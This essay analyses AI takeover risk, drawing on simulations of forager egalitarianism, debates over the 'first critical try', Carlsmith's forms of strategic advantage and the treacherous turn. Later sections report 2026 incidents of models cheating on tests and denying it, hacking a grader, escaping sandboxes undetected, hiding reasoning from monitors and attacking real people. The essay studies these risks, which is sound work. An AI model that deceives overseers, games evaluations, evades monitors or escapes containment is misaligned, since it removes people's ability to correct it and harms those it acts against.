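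When the researchers gradually increased the group's size, the chance of noticing a fight, or how long memories lasted, little changed at first. Then a small further increase took the group from no alliances to at least one very strong one. An alliance could still dominate everyone outside it. But if the young also took on their elders' friendships and enmities, larger alliances won more fights and attracted more members, and within several generations a single alliance could include the whole group.

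*The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) attributes the shift to egalitarianism to gossip. The simulated band has 15 males, each with a dominance score that reflects how much he wants to dominate others and resents being dominated. The score rises from zero at birth to a peak at age 25 and falls back to zero at 50. A coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by a gossip factor, which represents how well they can use language to organize. Without gossip the factor is zero, so the top male always wins.

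When the gossip factor reached about 0.15, a coalition of all 15 males began to outrank the top male, but the band could return to rule by one individual whenever an unusually domineering male reached his prime. Above about 0.35, these returns stopped. For a band of this size, the full coalition outranks the top male as long as his share of everyone's combined score is smaller than the gossip factor (leaving aside a correction of about 1 percent). A male with 30 percent of the total would be safe if the factor were 0.2, but not if it were 0.35. The better a coalition is at organizing, therefore, the stronger an upstart can become before it is too late to stop him.

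Calmettes and Weiss also allowed for free-riders, who join a coalition for its benefits but don't help in a fight. The change to equality still happened, but at a gossip factor of 0.18 instead of 0.15. The coalitions that prevailed always had cooperation above 95 percent of the maximum. The simulated band could keep trying new combinations until it found such a coalition, but people trying to stop an AI agent would have to spend part of their limited time searching for one.

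Both models start from assumptions that favor large coalitions, so they can't establish that early humans became equal in this way. They do suggest that the absence of a coalition today is weak evidence about whether one could form if conditions changed a little. "Sudden" here means that a small change in conditions makes a large difference to the result. The coalition could still take several generations to form, which would be far too slow for a response to an AI agent.

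The equality in these models is also fragile. In some runs of the simulation by Gavrilets and colleagues, the alliance fell apart soon after the last outsider joined, because its members had nobody left to fight but each other. The researchers speculate that humans later returned to hierarchy because weapons, food stores and information came to matter more than numbers. A few people could then become far stronger than the rest, and a large alliance no longer guaranteed victory. Powerful AI could have a similar effect, particularly if an agent can add to its own numbers by running more copies.

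### An illustration: the window when power doubles

Some invented numbers can show how much the speed of growth matters. Suppose that an AI agent becomes unstoppable when its power reaches a certain level, and that people notice it when it has a fraction *x* of that power. Suppose also that its power doubles every *d*. It then needs log₂(1/*x*) more doublings, so the window for leveling is

*t*₂ − *t*₁ = *d* × log₂(1/*x*)

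An agent that people notice when it has one-sixteenth of the power it needs for permanent dominance must double its power four more times. People have 24 months to stop it if each doubling takes 6 months, but only 8 weeks if each takes 2 weeks. A human coalition that needs 6 months to act would stop the slower agent with 18 months to spare but would be about four months too late to stop the faster one.

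| Share of the necessary power when people notice | Doubling time | Window | Result if people need 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 6 months | 24 months | In time |
| 1/16 | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | Too late |
| 1/256 | 2 weeks | 16 weeks | Too late |
| 1/8,192 | 2 weeks | 26 weeks | About even |

Noticing the fast agent much earlier helps surprisingly little. At 1/256, it has only a sixteenth of the power it has at 1/16 and is presumably much harder to recognize as a threat, but spotting it then adds only 8 weeks. To get 6 months, people would have to notice it at about 1/8,000. Slowing its growth would work better. If people could stretch the doubling time from 2 weeks to 7, they would have 28 weeks even after noticing it at 1/16. They could also prepare, so that they needed 6 weeks to act instead of 6 months.

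Real growth is unlikely to be this regular, and it may stall or speed up. The odds of stopping an agent could also worsen gradually, as they do for the allies in Svolik's model, with no sharp line at which it becomes unstoppable. Action in the seventh week might then be possible but much riskier than in the first. The formula also treats the necessary level of power as fixed, but that level would rise if people improved their defenses and fall if they came to depend on the agent or started fighting among themselves.

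The formula also leaves out the agent's reactions. A capable agent might conceal its growth, so that people notice it later, or speed up once it realized people were organizing against it.

### The cost of false alarms

Most early signs will probably turn out to be harmless. A simple rule for deciding whether to act on one is to compare the loss that people could expect if they did nothing with the cost of acting:

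probability that the danger is real × loss if it is > cost of acting

Suppose a sign has a 0.5 percent chance of being genuine, and ignoring a genuine one would lead to a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from ignoring the sign is 5. A sanction that would prevent this loss is worth using if it causes a loss of 1 itself, but not if it causes a loss of 100. Among 200 signs like this, about one would be genuine. Using the sanction with the smaller loss every time would lose 200 to save about 1,000, while using the one with the larger loss would lose 20,000 to save the same amount.

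This differs from the "one percent doctrine" attributed to the American vice president Dick Cheney, which treats an unlikely but very damaging event as if it were certain. Debs and Monteiro see that doctrine at work in the invasion of Iraq. In the example, it would mean replacing 0.5 percent with 100 percent, so any sanction costing less than 1,000 would seem justified. Comparing expected loss with cost can go wrong in a similar way. If people put the loss from an AI takeover high enough, even a tiny probability will seem to justify drastic action. They therefore need to count the full cost of acting, including the harm done if the suspicion is mistaken.

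The comparison also assumes that people must act now or never. If they could still act next month, it may be better to wait and see whether the evidence gets stronger. People have less need to wait when they can reverse a sanction, because they can act first and investigate afterwards. The Utku, for example, could stop shunning Jean Briggs once they understood her better. Waiting for evidence matters more before an action like the invasion of Iraq, which nobody could undo.

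Waiting is most dangerous when the only available sanction is expensive. To justify a cost of 100 in this example, people would need to believe there was a 10 percent chance of real danger, 20 times their starting estimate. If their estimate doubled every time the agent's power did, it would take a little over four doublings to reach 10 percent. An agent that started with one-sixteenth of the power it needed would be unstoppable after four. The sanction that cost 1 would have been worth using from the start.

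## The argument that a powerful AI leaves few chances to correct a mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that people could not correct a mistake about a powerful enough AI, because the AI would be able to stop them. If they are right, people have to restrain such an AI before it can resist, and will not get to learn from a failed attempt.

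### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and restated it in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. They divide the development of AI into two periods. In the first, no AI is powerful enough to kill its makers or to resist correction. In the second, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), or a group of them, could kill everyone if it preferred to. The argument goes roughly like this:

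1. Developers can safely test a method of alignment, meaning a way of getting an AI to pursue the goals they intend, only on AIs that could not defeat them.
2. The method also has to work on AIs that could.
3. These AIs face different choices. A weak AI that judges its situation correctly sees no realistic way to take over, while a strong one does.
4. A method can therefore pass every safe test and still fail once an AI has a real chance of taking over.
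5. If it fails then, nobody will be in a position to fix it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a coworker named Bob the dictator of a country. People could first test him by making him mock dictator of a town and seeing whether he abused his power. But the townspeople would be watching and could still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behavior there would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

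Developers could make their tests more realistic by tricking an AI into believing that it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on AIs that are easy enough to trick. Developers could also try to predict what an AI would do with real power by studying its internal workings. But that prediction would depend on an untested theory of how the AI's mind works, and that mind may change a great deal as the AI becomes more capable or builds successors.

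They also tell a story about aliens who offer Earth great wealth for completing a delivery to another star, but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists discover Newtonian mechanics, which correctly predicts almost everything they can measure, and want to go ahead. Newton's laws break down near the speed of light, but the only hints of this are small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who refused permission because of that anomaly would be right but would seem absurd.

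The story shows that a theory can pass an enormous number of tests and then fail under new conditions, but not how often that happens. Newtonian mechanics also worked for something nobody had done before, which was getting people to the Moon.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that he is not calling any of the problem's difficulties impossible for human scientists with 100 years and unlimited retries. He thinks people will fail because they will not have those retries.

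### Space probes and the Maginot Line

A mistake can disable the mechanism that developers built to fix mistakes. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, gives the example of NASA's Viking 1 lander. Engineers designed the lander to accept software updates by radio, since nobody could go to Mars to repair it. Six years after it landed, they sent an update to protect its failing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates. The engineers tried to guess where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

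NASA could use the radio link to fix many kinds of fault, but not a fault in the link itself. AI developers are in a similar position, because they can shut a model down or retrain it only while those methods still work. Their position may be worse than NASA's, because a misaligned agent might try to disable those methods, while a spacecraft fault could only damage the link by accident.

Yudkowsky's second example is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during 11 months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes and knew all the relevant physics, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months in space.

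The third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to prevent a sudden German victory. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an invading army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to move troops there. In 1940 the Germans came through faster than expected, protected by aircraft, and France fell. The French had learned a great deal from the First World War, but some of those lessons were wrong for the Second.

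A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that all three failures depend on two rates: how fast a system goes off course and how fast people can correct it. The French, for instance, overestimated how long the Germans would take (*t*₂ − *t*₁) and underestimated how long they themselves would take (*R*), so they thought that *R* was smaller than *t*₂ − *t*₁.

Yudkowsky chose these examples, however, because they are all failures. Having only one try makes failure permanent, but it doesn't by itself make failure likely. Yudkowsky acknowledges that most space probes succeed. He credits this to engineers who understand their machines well and refuse projects they don't understand, and he thinks AI developers meet neither condition. Another commenter points out that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and its plan worked.

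### Four ways AIs could be in a position to take over

Carlsmith separates these two ideas in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Anyone who takes a sip from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because if the water contained a deadly poison, they could not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because the water is almost certainly safe. People also sometimes get difficult things, such as the Moon landing, right the first time by practicing in situations that are similar enough but less dangerous. He thinks the real worry about AI is that such practice may not teach people enough.

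His analysis starts from the point when AIs first get a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, people are safe because the AIs could not take over if they tried, but afterwards people are safe only if the AIs choose not to try. He distinguishes four forms the advantage could take.

| Advantage | What would be true | What disaster requires | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent could take over without help from other AI agents | That agent tries | Keep the rest of the world strong relative to every single agent |
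| Coordination | A set of agents could take over together and are able to coordinate | They all try, and they coordinate | Rely less on AI agents to restrain one another, and keep them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose power if a set of agents all sought it within a short period, even separately | They all do so within that period | Very hard, since it is not enough to stop them from coordinating |
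| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a longer period | They all do so at some time in that period | Notice and correct each case before the others |

An AI agent with a unilateral advantage would be stronger than everyone else combined, the kind of dominance that foragers feared. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI agent or human from gaining such an advantage. This would require spreading power widely and continually improving defenses, and it would be difficult if one agent started far ahead or could gain power very quickly.

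Whether an AI agent has a unilateral advantage depends partly on what counts as one agent. Carlsmith would count copies of a model as a single agent if they share a common origin and are working toward the same results. He compares them to a person's clones, who would be rivals if they were selfish but would all want the same things if they were altruistic. A thousand copies of one model might therefore have a unilateral advantage together even if no copy was dangerous alone.

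Preventing any one AI agent from gaining a unilateral advantage may give AI agents a coordination advantage. People may need a superintelligent AI to defend their computers against a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to supervise an assistant whose work they can't follow. Each agent would then be weaker than all the others combined, like a member of a forager band, but most of that combined strength would also belong to AI agents. People could restrain any one agent with the help of the rest, but not all of them at once.

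The alliances that killed tyrants in forager bands were also a danger to everyone else, but their members were not much stronger than the rest of the band and depended on it. A group of superintelligent agents might be much stronger than people and not depend on them.

Carlsmith thinks that AI agents will probably get a coordination advantage eventually if development continues unabated, but he sees some ways to delay it. AI systems that are not agents, tools that humans can check for themselves, or humans could do some of the restraining. Some forms of defense may be much easier than attack. People could also deny the agents any private channel for making plans. That might work on AIs only somewhat more capable than humans, but he doubts it would work on far more capable ones whose dealings people can't understand.

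Cutting off communication between AI agents would not prevent a correlated disaster, because several agents can act at the same time without any agreement. A war or natural disaster might improve many agents' chances of success at once. One agent's open attempt could also prompt others to join in, either to share in its success or because they expected people to be stricter afterwards. A coalition trying to stop them would have no conspiracy to uncover and would have to restrain many agents quickly.

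A coalition has much more left to do in the long-term case. Carlsmith imagines one agent escaping from a laboratory and copying itself on servers in one country, and another later doing the same elsewhere. People may have dealt with the first escape before the second begins if the two are six months apart, but they have to deal with both at once if the gap is only days.

This could get worse quickly if escapes became more frequent. Suppose that an agent escapes every *g* days and that people need *R* days to contain each one. On average, *R*/*g* agents will be at large. To use invented numbers, if containment takes 60 days and escapes come 180 days apart, one agent will be at large a third of the time and none otherwise. If escapes come every 3 days, about 20 agents will be at large at once. This calculation applies only if people can work on all of them in parallel. With an escape every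 3 days, a single team handling them one at a time would fall further behind every week.

### Whether there will be many tries

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett rejects the idea of a "first try" in a comment on *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a guide for philanthropists. He writes that the first AIs with general abilities are too weak to disempower humanity and that their capabilities have been growing in fairly small steps, so developers will have many attempts at aligning such systems before one becomes stronger than everyone else. If "first try" just means the system that finally disempowers people, he thinks "last try" would be a better term.

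Barnett is right that the word "first" is misleading, but changing it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument, because people would still have to pass the last test without being able to retake it. The earlier tries can improve their chances of passing.

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that there will be a sharp line between the periods before and after AI becomes powerful. He expects AIs to surpass humans at different skills at different times, while people use AI to strengthen their defenses and their research. He also objects that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned.

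Barak also retells the story about Bob with a long series of Bobs. The early ones do an intern's work, later ones manage teams of other Bobs, and eventually one might run a real town and then a province. For people to get no warning, every Bob would have to seem perfectly helpful until the day one became dictator of the world. The Bobs would have to hide their real aims without fail while still making mistakes at their other tasks. Barak thinks this is highly unlikely. He expects failures of increasing size along the way, so if things end badly, it will be because people had many chances to correct the problem and missed them all.

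Yudkowsky replied to Barak that the problem remains however gradual progress is. At some point, he argued, people go from failures they can observe and learn from to a failure that "kills the observer", and what they learned before that point has to still work after it. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of the book against Clara Collier's review, similarly argues that a weak AI's failed takeover might teach people something useful but would not give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

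Another commenter on Barak's essay explains how lessons from weaker AIs might not apply to stronger ones even if progress was gradual. Suppose AIs above some level of capability, *X*, can reliably hide bad intentions, but cannot take over until they reach a much higher level, *Y*. Researchers could then catch and study deceptive AIs only below *X*, and methods based on those AIs would have to keep working up to *Y*. The AIs they caught might also differ from those that deceived well enough to escape notice.

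This seems to be the most important point in dispute. Barak's argument works if AIs with bad aims reveal those aims before they learn to hide them well, or if they never learn to hide them perfectly. Yudkowsky's works if the AIs become good at hiding their aims first. Analogies with spacecraft can't settle which is more likely, because that depends on the order in which AIs acquire particular abilities.

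Some of the disagreement has been about what Yudkowsky means. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments before it. Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second. Yudkowsky also rejects the second in the 2026 essay, where he writes that NASA learned a lot from earlier probes but not enough to get the Mars Observer to Mars.

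The remaining disagreement is about how much people can learn from weaker AIs. In a comment on the same essay, the alignment researcher Sam Marks argues that every new level of capability brings some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks work on weaker AIs can substantially reduce that chance, depending on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. This repeats for a limited number of rounds, until there is a catastrophe or people have built AIs that can safely handle the rest. Marks thinks Yudkowsky has never properly explained why work on weaker AIs should help so little.

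As an invented example, suppose there are five rounds, each with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 41 percent. If work on weaker AIs halves the risk in every round, the total falls to about 23 percent, which is a large improvement but still a terrible risk to take. Someone who agrees with Marks about the value of experiments could therefore also agree with Yudkowsky that developers should not go ahead yet.

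### Losing control before anyone notices

Carlsmith thinks that people may not know when they are facing the decisive test. There may be no exact moment at which an AI gets a decisive strategic advantage, only a succession of AIs that are each more likely than the last to succeed if they try.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo goes further in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), arguing that the important date is when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. This could come years before any AI is in charge. In the first of his three examples, a company has safely confined a superhuman agent that nobody knows how to align, but competitors will soon release their own and there is no time to talk them out of it. Kokotajlo argues that people have already lost at that point, even though the competitors' agents might take years to conquer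 the world.

In Kokotajlo's second example, much weaker AIs have spread through the economy and are making so much money that slowing their development is politically impossible. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments and AI companies can no longer take the danger seriously. In both cases, people have become unable to form a coalition, even if no AI is seeking power or able to take it.

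People in the second and third cases have not strictly passed the point of no return, because they could still turn the AIs off if they agreed to. *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* discusses a "soft" point of no return, at which shutdown is possible in theory but there is no longer enough political will for it. One objection raised there is that political will comes and goes, so losing it need not be final. This is a fair criticism of the name, but it offers only limited comfort, because the AIs may become impossible to turn off before the will returns.

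Kokotajlo adds that influence may decline over several years rather than disappear on a single day. Either way, a coalition can't safely plan to act at the last moment. If it needs six months and believes it has a year, but its estimate could be off by nine months, it may already be too late.

### Why forager success is limited evidence

Foragers rarely had only one chance to get a decision right, since they could usually reverse a mistaken sanction and could often still act when they were late. Their failures also stayed local, so the shaman who intimidated his neighbors in Greenland had no effect on anyone in the Kalahari.

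The foragers' record therefore doesn't show how likely a single attempt to stop an upstart was to succeed. Suppose each attempt had a 50 percent chance of working and a band could try five times. The band would succeed at least once about 97 percent of the time. An anthropologist would find hardly any bands with rulers and might conclude that foragers were excellent at stopping upstarts, even though half of their attempts had failed. People who were just as good at it but had only one attempt would end up with a ruler half of the time.

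Forager experience is most relevant to AI failures that stay small and separate, as with the agents that escape six months apart, because people could handle one badly and learn to do better with the next. It is least relevant to a unilateral advantage, because if one agent disempowered everyone, people would have no other band to join.

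## Whether warning shots will come in time

Barak expects AIs with bad aims to reveal them while they are still weak, but Yudkowsky expects them to learn to hide those aims first. Even if Barak is right and warning shots come, people might still fail to understand what they had seen.

People use "warning shot" for events of very different sizes. Some mean a failed attempt by an AI agent to take over the world. Others would count an agent that tricks a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Someone could therefore expect a lot of fraud by AI agents but no failed takeovers, without contradiction.

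### Why a dangerous agent might give itself away

Humans often deceive one another without waiting until they have enough power to take over. Some get caught, so everyone knows that humans deceive. If AI agents are similar, they will lie and steal for small gains long before they can do anything worse, and people will catch some of them.

Some AI systems already misbehave, but they are still too clumsy to do it unnoticed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave five leading models a set of cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

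Developers also replace their models often, so a misaligned model may expect them to retrain or retire it within months. If it can't count on a better opportunity later, it might try something with a poor chance of success, such as seizing a laboratory's computers.

An AI agent's abilities are likely to be uneven. It could be very good at breaking into computers but bad at predicting how people will respond, and so attempt something it can't finish. If AI progress stalled, agents might stay for years at a level where they could do serious damage but not take over, which would leave more time for such mistakes.

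One participant in an online debate among alignment researchers estimated the chances of various warning shots when GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was still among the best. The estimates assume that capabilities grow without sudden jumps and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs could do each kind of damage. The participant gave a 95 percent chance to minor incidents, such as a cleaning robot sweeping dust under the rug although it knows its owner would object, and 90 percent to incidents comparable to crimes, such as an AI embezzling from the company it runs. The participant gave 60 percent to major incidents, such as an AI secretly blowing up a building, and only 20 percent to an AI trying and failing to take over the world.

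These are one person's guesses, but events so far fit them fairly well. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 to find out how an evaluation would grade them. A person could go to prison for that, but it was far from an attempt to take over the world.

### Why it might wait instead

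In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the "treacherous turn." A weak AI with bad goals cooperates because people would otherwise shut it down or change it. It stops cooperating once it is too strong for them to do either. Its good behavior while weak therefore reveals little about its goals.

Bostrom also imagined a long period in which accidents become rarer as AIs become smarter. Driverless cars, for example, crash less often with each improvement. People would reasonably conclude that smarter AIs are safer, and they would be most confident of this just before it stopped being true.

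A ship's captain who fears a mutiny has a similar problem. He is unlikely to see a small, failed mutiny first, because the sailors will keep quiet until enough of them are ready to join. Even if their strength and resentment grow gradually, he may get no warning.

The mutiny suggests that warning shots may not come even if AI capabilities improve gradually, though some people think only a sudden jump could prevent them. If an AI agent learns to hide its aims and judge its chances before it is able to take over, its first attempt will probably succeed.

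A simple calculation shows when an agent would prefer to wait. Let *s*₁ be the agent's estimate of its chance of success if it acts now, and *s*₂ its estimate if it acts later. Let *k* be the chance that it, or a successor with the same goals, will still be around to try. If it cares only about success, it will wait when

*k* × *s*₂ > *s*₁

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI agent would have a 5 percent chance of taking control if it tried now and an 80 percent chance if it tried later. Let *k* be the chance that developers don't replace it with something that has different goals before then. The agent will wait unless *k* is below about 6 percent, so it will act now only if such a replacement is nearly certain. But if it wrongly believes its present chance is 50 percent, it will act now if *k* is below about 63 percent. Frequent replacement therefore does little on its own to make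 a dangerous agent reveal itself, but it could do a lot if the agent also badly overestimates its present chance.

Differences between models also make a warning shot more likely. If 20 models each had a 10 percent chance of acting too early, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 88 percent. If all 20 shared the same strengths and blind spots because developers had trained them in similar ways, the chance would be closer to 10 percent.

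The calculation applies only to an agent deciding whether to risk everything. An agent that cheats on a test because training rewarded cheating has no reason to hold back, and neither does one that wants something small and can get it before anyone notices. So people will probably see plenty of minor misconduct, and they have already seen some, but this does not mean they will also see a takeover attempt fail before one succeeds.

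### Judging an agent that nobody has known for long

Foragers had an advantage in spotting danger early, because a band had usually known an upstart since he was a child. His neighbors had seen him hungry, angry and lucky at hunting, and they pooled their observations through gossip. Even if he hid a plan from them, they would probably know his temperament. The Utku were wary even of Inuttiaq's perfect self-control, because they knew enough about people to wonder what lay behind it.

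Adults laugh when a toddler threatens to kill them because they have seen how toddlers usually turn out. Nobody has watched an AI model develop into a superintelligence, so nobody knows which early faults it would outgrow.

Developers have some advantages over a forager's neighbors. They can put a model in the same situation a thousand times, and many models write out their reasoning as they work, so another AI system can read it and raise an alarm. But these methods depend on the model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere, and on its written reasoning showing what it is doing.

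Both conditions are becoming less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The institute had already predicted trouble in May in *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on interviews with 25 experts. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the changes have come faster than they anticipated.

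*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its reasoning. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still had difficulty doing so throughout very long texts.

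The institute also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, while earlier models did so in less than 15 percent. The result is less alarming because the model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, the institute tested a version without safeguards, and the monitor could see only the model's actions. Monitors also caught almost every escape that required the most complicated steps. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

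Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of runs, 凤凰网科技 reports. The suspicion becomes a problem if it makes the model behave better, but it is not deceptive in itself, since many tests are obviously artificial.

Anthropic has examined its models' internal activity for signs that they recognize tests. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about how the model's behavior changed as a result. Without that information, nobody can tell how far to discount a good test result. At OpenAI, some models reasoned so elaborately about how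 their situation was set up that researchers found it hard to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a Chinese model that occasionally reasons about how its actions in training will shape later models. The researchers, who work at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had done nothing to prompt this reasoning. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A misaligned model could use the same reasoning to behave well in training so that training wouldn't change its goals. That would raise *k* in the calculation above, and an agent that expects its goals to survive has less reason to act early.

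These results show that models are getting better at some of the things a treacherous turn would require, while they still seem far from being able to take over. Yudkowsky fears this order of events, and Barak considers it unlikely. None of the results shows that a current model has dangerous goals. Researchers also found these abilities because the models were not good enough to prevent it, and Højmark and Newman did so by reading the model's transcripts.

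### How people explain the warnings they get

Whether an event was a warning shot is open to interpretation, because nothing terrible has happened at that point and anyone who prefers to can call the event harmless. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. It could not carry out the threats, and people shared them as jokes and set them to music while Microsoft patched the software. By the time later models did similar things, the behavior no longer seemed new.

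Some people conclude from the near misses of the Cold War that the world was lucky to escape a nuclear war, while others conclude that such a war was never very likely. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a long series of earlier faults that workers had learned to ignore because nothing bad had come of them.

People also disagree about the incidents of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the AI safety community has largely treated them as a crisis for alignment, and they look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major cases of agents evading containment, but criticizes the word "rogue" for treating software as a person and obscuring the important issues. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) also rejects the word but accepts that AI agents pose risks.

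How people explain an incident affects what they do next. Those who blame a badly built sandbox will build a better one, while those who blame the agent's goals will see a better sandbox as only a temporary solution. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, observes that AI companies moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer's incidents, but argues that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up.

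A model can excuse an attack by reasoning that its targets aren't real. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it pressed a real software developer to approve harmful code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

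Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing the original attack as a misunderstanding by a model that thought it was playing a game. They recommend that testers treat such behavior as important evidence whatever the model appears to believe about its surroundings. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum, the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. The cause could be better training, or the models could just be better at recognizing a test. In the second case, people might think they had fixed the problem when it had only become harder to detect.

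Yudkowsky and Soares expect most warnings to be wasted in this way. In *Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025), part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that people used to say the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs then did both in laboratory settings, and most people paid little attention. The escapes were rare and the scenarios contrived, so people always had a reason not to worry. They also note that harm does not grow in proportion to capability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

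They think any disaster people survive will come from a fairly weak AI and may therefore teach the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist tricked an AI into helping with an attack, AI companies might reply that a smarter model would have seen through the trick, and use the disaster as a reason to build one.

The Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to work out the probable cause, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. By contrast, when an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

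More optimistically, accidents may be useful to engineers even when they don't change public opinion. Investigators reconstruct each air crash in detail, and aircraft become safer as a result. The investigation of Mythos 5 was a step in this direction, because the researchers recreated the incident and learned something specific about how the model behaves. But they did not trace the behavior to its cause, as NASA could trace a fire to a wire.

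Forecasts also suggest that skeptics would be hard to persuade. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent. They said they would raise this to only 0.25 percent if AI incidents had killed 100,000 people or done more than 10 billion dollars of damage. They would raise it to 1 percent if an evaluation found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

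Oddly, a test result would change their opinion more than 100,000 deaths would. They may expect such a disaster to provoke a strong response, which would make a later catastrophe less likely. In that case, their small change of opinion would be a hopeful sign. Or they may see mass deaths as evidence that AI is dangerous in ordinary ways, and the ability to avoid shutdown as evidence about losing control. The second kind of evidence is more relevant to leveling, and a test could in principle provide it without anybody dying.

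### What a useful warning would need

A 2026 framework by researchers who want a halt to the development of more capable AI lists eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action.

| Criterion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening |
| Timely | It happens while a response could still work |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people |
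| Sudden | It happens too fast for people to get used to it |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development |
| Available response | Somebody has a workable policy ready |

Two cyberattacks show that how impressive an attack is technically is a bad guide to its effect on the public. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never touched the pipeline's controls, but people felt it far more strongly because the company stopped pumping and drivers waited in long lines for gas.

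A pandemic started with the help of AI would be visceral and sudden, but it would probably be too hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza came from, and showing that AI had played a part would be harder still. The pandemic might also fail to cause a backlash against AI, since people would want AI to help them find a cure. Military uses of AI tend to increase support for it, because a government that sees AI win battles wants more of it. Armed robots have also spread in small steps, from drones to ground vehicles, and no single step has caused a worldwide shock.

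The researchers conclude that a warning shot may never produce an adequate response. Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose an event has happened and has an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each of the other seven criteria. The chance that it meets them all is only about 21 percent. With five such events, the chance that at least one meets them all rises to about 69 percent. But each event makes the next less surprising, so the chance could be lower for five small incidents spread over several years.

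The criterion of backlash may also be too demanding for leveling. It makes sense for people who want to halt AI development in general, but a coalition that wants to stop one particular agent doesn't need the public to turn against AI, just as the !Kung could restrain a good hunter without turning against hunting.

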